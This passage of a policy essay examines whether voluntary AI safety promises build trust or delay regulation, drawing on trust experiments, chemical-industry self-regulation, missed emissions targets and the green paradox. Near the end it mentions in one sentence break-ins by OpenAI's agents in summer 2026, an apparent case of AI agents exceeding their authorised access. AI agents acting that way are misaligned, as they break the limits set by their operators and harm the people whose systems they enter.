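The broken promises also made the next promise less effective. Before the third round, some participants received a new promise that the partner would always return $9. This promise raised trusting choices in that round by 58 points among people who had not been deceived, but by only about 7 points among those who had. An apology made no significant difference. In the long run, good behaviour restored trust just as well without a new promise.

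In the assurance game, a developer holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If it starts out 20 percent sure, a promise that adds 58 percentage points would bring it to 78 percent and it would hold back, but a promise that adds only 7 would bring it to 27 percent and it would race. Real developers' confidence won't shift by these exact amounts, but a company that wastes its first promise may be unable to persuade its rivals with a later one that matters more.

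Trust may recover less easily outside the laboratory. Schweitzer and colleagues showed participants what their partner would have returned even when the participants had passed nothing, whereas people who stop dealing with someone often can't see that person improve. But the partner in the experiment lied twice in a row, which is more serious than openly withdrawing a promise before it falls due, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

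The evidence from AI is mixed. Critics such as Habryka trust Anthropic less since it dropped its promise to pause, but seven months later Altman was still willing to match Anthropic's promise on evaluators. Distrust may last longer between governments. American officials were suspicious of Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium on nuclear testing because the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961.

### Promises in place of law

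The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash observes in a chapter for the National Academies that trade associations write such codes in industries that citizens and governments distrust. By 2023 citizens and governments were beginning to distrust the AI industry too.

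Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies graded their own progress, with no outside check required, and by 2000 the association had expelled nobody for falling short. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that about 1,500 companies reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. It weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

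Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that these companies had the most to gain, because membership could work as a "smoke screen", making careful and careless companies look alike. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made companies clean up faster, and concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. If the same holds for AI, the developers most eager to sign a voluntary accord may include some of the least careful.

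That study measured pollution and did not test whether Responsible Care held back legislation. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* argues that the trade association used voluntary improvements to discourage new rules, while the chemical company DuPont used them to encourage rules that would raise its rivals' costs. Voluntary action can therefore help or hinder a law, depending on what the companies behind it want.

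The programme's defenders reply that it improved. The industry said it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later said that his research with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise. He wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. If he is right, legislators who drop their plans for a law because companies have made a voluntary promise make it less likely that the companies will keep it.

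Nobody appears to have measured whether voluntary promises delayed AI legislation, though the timing is suggestive. In July 2023 seven companies told the White House they would keep their commitments until regulation arrived, and more than three years later Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. But opponents of regulation such as Sacks give other reasons for opposing it, and in California the companies' frameworks helped shape SB 53. The fear that voluntary promises will take the place of AI legislation is therefore reasonable, but the evidence for it comes mainly from other industries.

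A voluntary promise can be worth having even if it makes a law somewhat less likely. Suppose a law would reduce some risk by 10 units, and a promise would reduce it by 2 whether or not the law passes. The promise does more harm than good only if it lowers the chance of the law by more than 20 percentage points. If the promise reduces the risk by only half a unit, that threshold drops to 5 points. Promises that achieve little but impress legislators are therefore the most likely to do net harm.

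### Failures that nobody notices

Companies have been promising to cut greenhouse gas emissions for long enough that researchers can check many of the results. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined 1,041 companies with targets due in 2020, using company reports to CDP, an organisation that collects corporate climate data.

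| What happened to the target | Companies | Share | Companies that issued a press release on the outcome | Companies whose outcome the media covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Dropped without a reported outcome | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

The airline Finnair was one of the companies that dropped a target. When 2020 arrived, its financial statements did not mention the old goal, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had set two new goals, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. Among companies whose emissions allowed Jiang and colleagues to calculate the result of a dropped target, 63 percent would have missed it, though some companies may have had good reasons to replace a target with a more ambitious one.

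Companies that missed their targets saw no significant drop in share price or environmental ratings. Media coverage did not become significantly more negative, and shareholders did not put forward significantly more environmental proposals. Ratings and coverage had improved when companies first announced the targets, so a company could benefit from announcing a target even if it later missed it.

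Of the 88 companies that missed their targets, 16 said so plainly in their sustainability reports. The media covered only three of the 88, all among those 16. In the days around the news, shares in Kraft Heinz fell 5.8 percent and those in FedEx 4.2 percent, after adjusting for the wider market. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases can't prove that the coverage caused the losses, but they suggest that a company that admits missing a target may fare worse than one that keeps quiet.

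The study is limited because companies chose whether to set a target and reported their own results, and because the pandemic disrupted emissions in 2020. Jiang and colleagues repeated their tests without the industries hit hardest by the pandemic and still found no penalty. They also found that companies that set targets later tended to have worse environmental records, perhaps because they had seen that missing a target brought no penalty. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk.

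Outsiders watch AI developers more closely than they watched most of those 1,041 companies. There are only a few frontier developers, and bloggers and researchers compare successive versions of their policies line by line. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause drew criticism at once. Quieter changes, such as its earlier removal of the promise to define ASL-4 in advance, have attracted less attention. The public learned that OpenAI's safety team had not received its promised computing power only because people familiar with the team spoke to a reporter. So AI companies do miss commitments without announcing it, but nobody has calculated how often.

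SB 53 makes it harder to quietly drop a promise, but only if the promise is in the developer's framework under that law. Jiang and colleagues suggest setting dates in advance for announcing results, as companies do for their earnings. A developer that promised a pause or a share of its computing power could name a day to report whether it had kept its word, which would make silence on that day easy to notice.

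### A rush before the limit

An announced limit can increase the activity it is meant to reduce, because people hurry to finish before it takes effect. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn called the climate version of this problem the *green paradox*. Suppose the owner of an oil field can sell a barrel for $50 today or $55 next year, and can earn 5 percent interest on the money. Next year's $55 is worth $52.38 today, so the owner waits. If the government announces a tax of $10 a barrel from next year, waiting would leave the owner $45, which is worth only $42.86 today, so the owner sells now and the emissions happen sooner.

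In *The blue paradox* (2019), McDermott and colleagues used satellite data to track boats around the Phoenix Islands in the Pacific, where Kiribati planned to ban commercial fishing from January 2015. Fishing more than doubled once people knew the area was likely to close. The extra catch left the reserve about as depleted as if the ban had started a year and a half later.

Announcing a limit early doesn't always cause a rush to pollute before it takes effect. Di Maria and colleagues (2014), in *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?*, studied American power plants between the announcement of limits on sulphur pollution in 1990 and their introduction in 1995. Coal prices fell, as the theory predicts, but the plants did not burn more high-sulphur coal. The researchers concluded that market conditions and other rules had probably prevented a rush.

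Whether AI developers would rush depends on what they could gain by acting first and whether they can speed up. If a limit exempted existing models, developers would benefit from finishing a large training run the day before it began. If they had three months' notice of a six-month pause and doubled their training in that time, they would cancel half the pause's effect. But developers that already use nearly all their chips have less spare capacity than fishing fleets, which can bring in boats from elsewhere. To speed up, these developers would have to take computing power from their customers or from safety research.

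The best evidence of a rush in AI comes from chip purchases. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter American export controls. The United States tightened the controls two months later. The companies also wanted chips for ordinary commercial reasons, so only part of the order was a rush. One government could impose those controls, so the companies had much more reason to expect them than to expect a voluntary slowdown.

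The pacing announcements of 2026 have produced no comparable evidence. Google and Anthropic both released new models in the weeks after Amodei's September essay, but had probably been preparing them for months. Developers also had no deadline to beat, because neither Amodei nor OpenAI had given a date for industry-wide limits. A firm date would make any agreement more believable but also increase the risk of a rush to beat it. Governments could reduce that risk by applying a limit to every training run that began after the day they announced it, even if enforcement started later.

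### Whether early announcements are worse than late ones

An early promise gives rivals time to match it and engineers time to build the safeguards it requires, but it also leaves more time for something to go wrong. If a company had a 20 percent chance each year of dropping a promise because of new leaders, new rivals or a shortage of money, the promise would have only a 51 percent chance of lasting three years. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months. A late promise avoids much of this uncertainty, but by then the developer may have bought the chips and started training, which would make it more tempted to race and its rivals more suspicious.

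One argument for committing early is that even an unmet promise gives critics a standard to cite. British chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in 1989, and critics used its tenth anniversary to press for stronger regulation, according to Process Engineering's *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action* (2000). NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* uses missed and abandoned emissions targets in the same way. In AI, 60 British parliamentarians cited the Seoul commitments when they complained about Google's late safety documents, and without those commitments they could not have accused Google of breaking its word.

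The opposing view is that audiences stop listening to people who repeatedly raise the alarm and then do nothing. Tornado warnings offer some evidence, since most are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher rate of false alarms. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim and colleagues, 2019), a survey of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states, found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether its residents took shelter. Many residents did not know how common false alarms were, and people can't become less responsive because of false alarms they haven't noticed.

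AI companies have warned of harms that did not occur, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Sceptics cite such episodes, but no study seems to have tested whether they make the public or legislators take later warnings less seriously. Support for a slowdown among AI employees and executives grew in 2026 after several years of warnings, which suggests that some people were still listening. But the break-ins by OpenAI's agents that summer may have persuaded people who had ignored earlier statements.

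The two views concern different kinds of announcement. Critics can cite a promise only if it was specific enough to break, as the Seoul deadline was. A general warning that AI may soon need to slow down gives them nothing to enforce, and people may still discount it if no slowdown follows. A developer that isn't ready to promise a pause could instead promise to publish, by a set date, the test results that would make it pause. It could keep that promise whatever its rivals did, and anyone could see whether it had.
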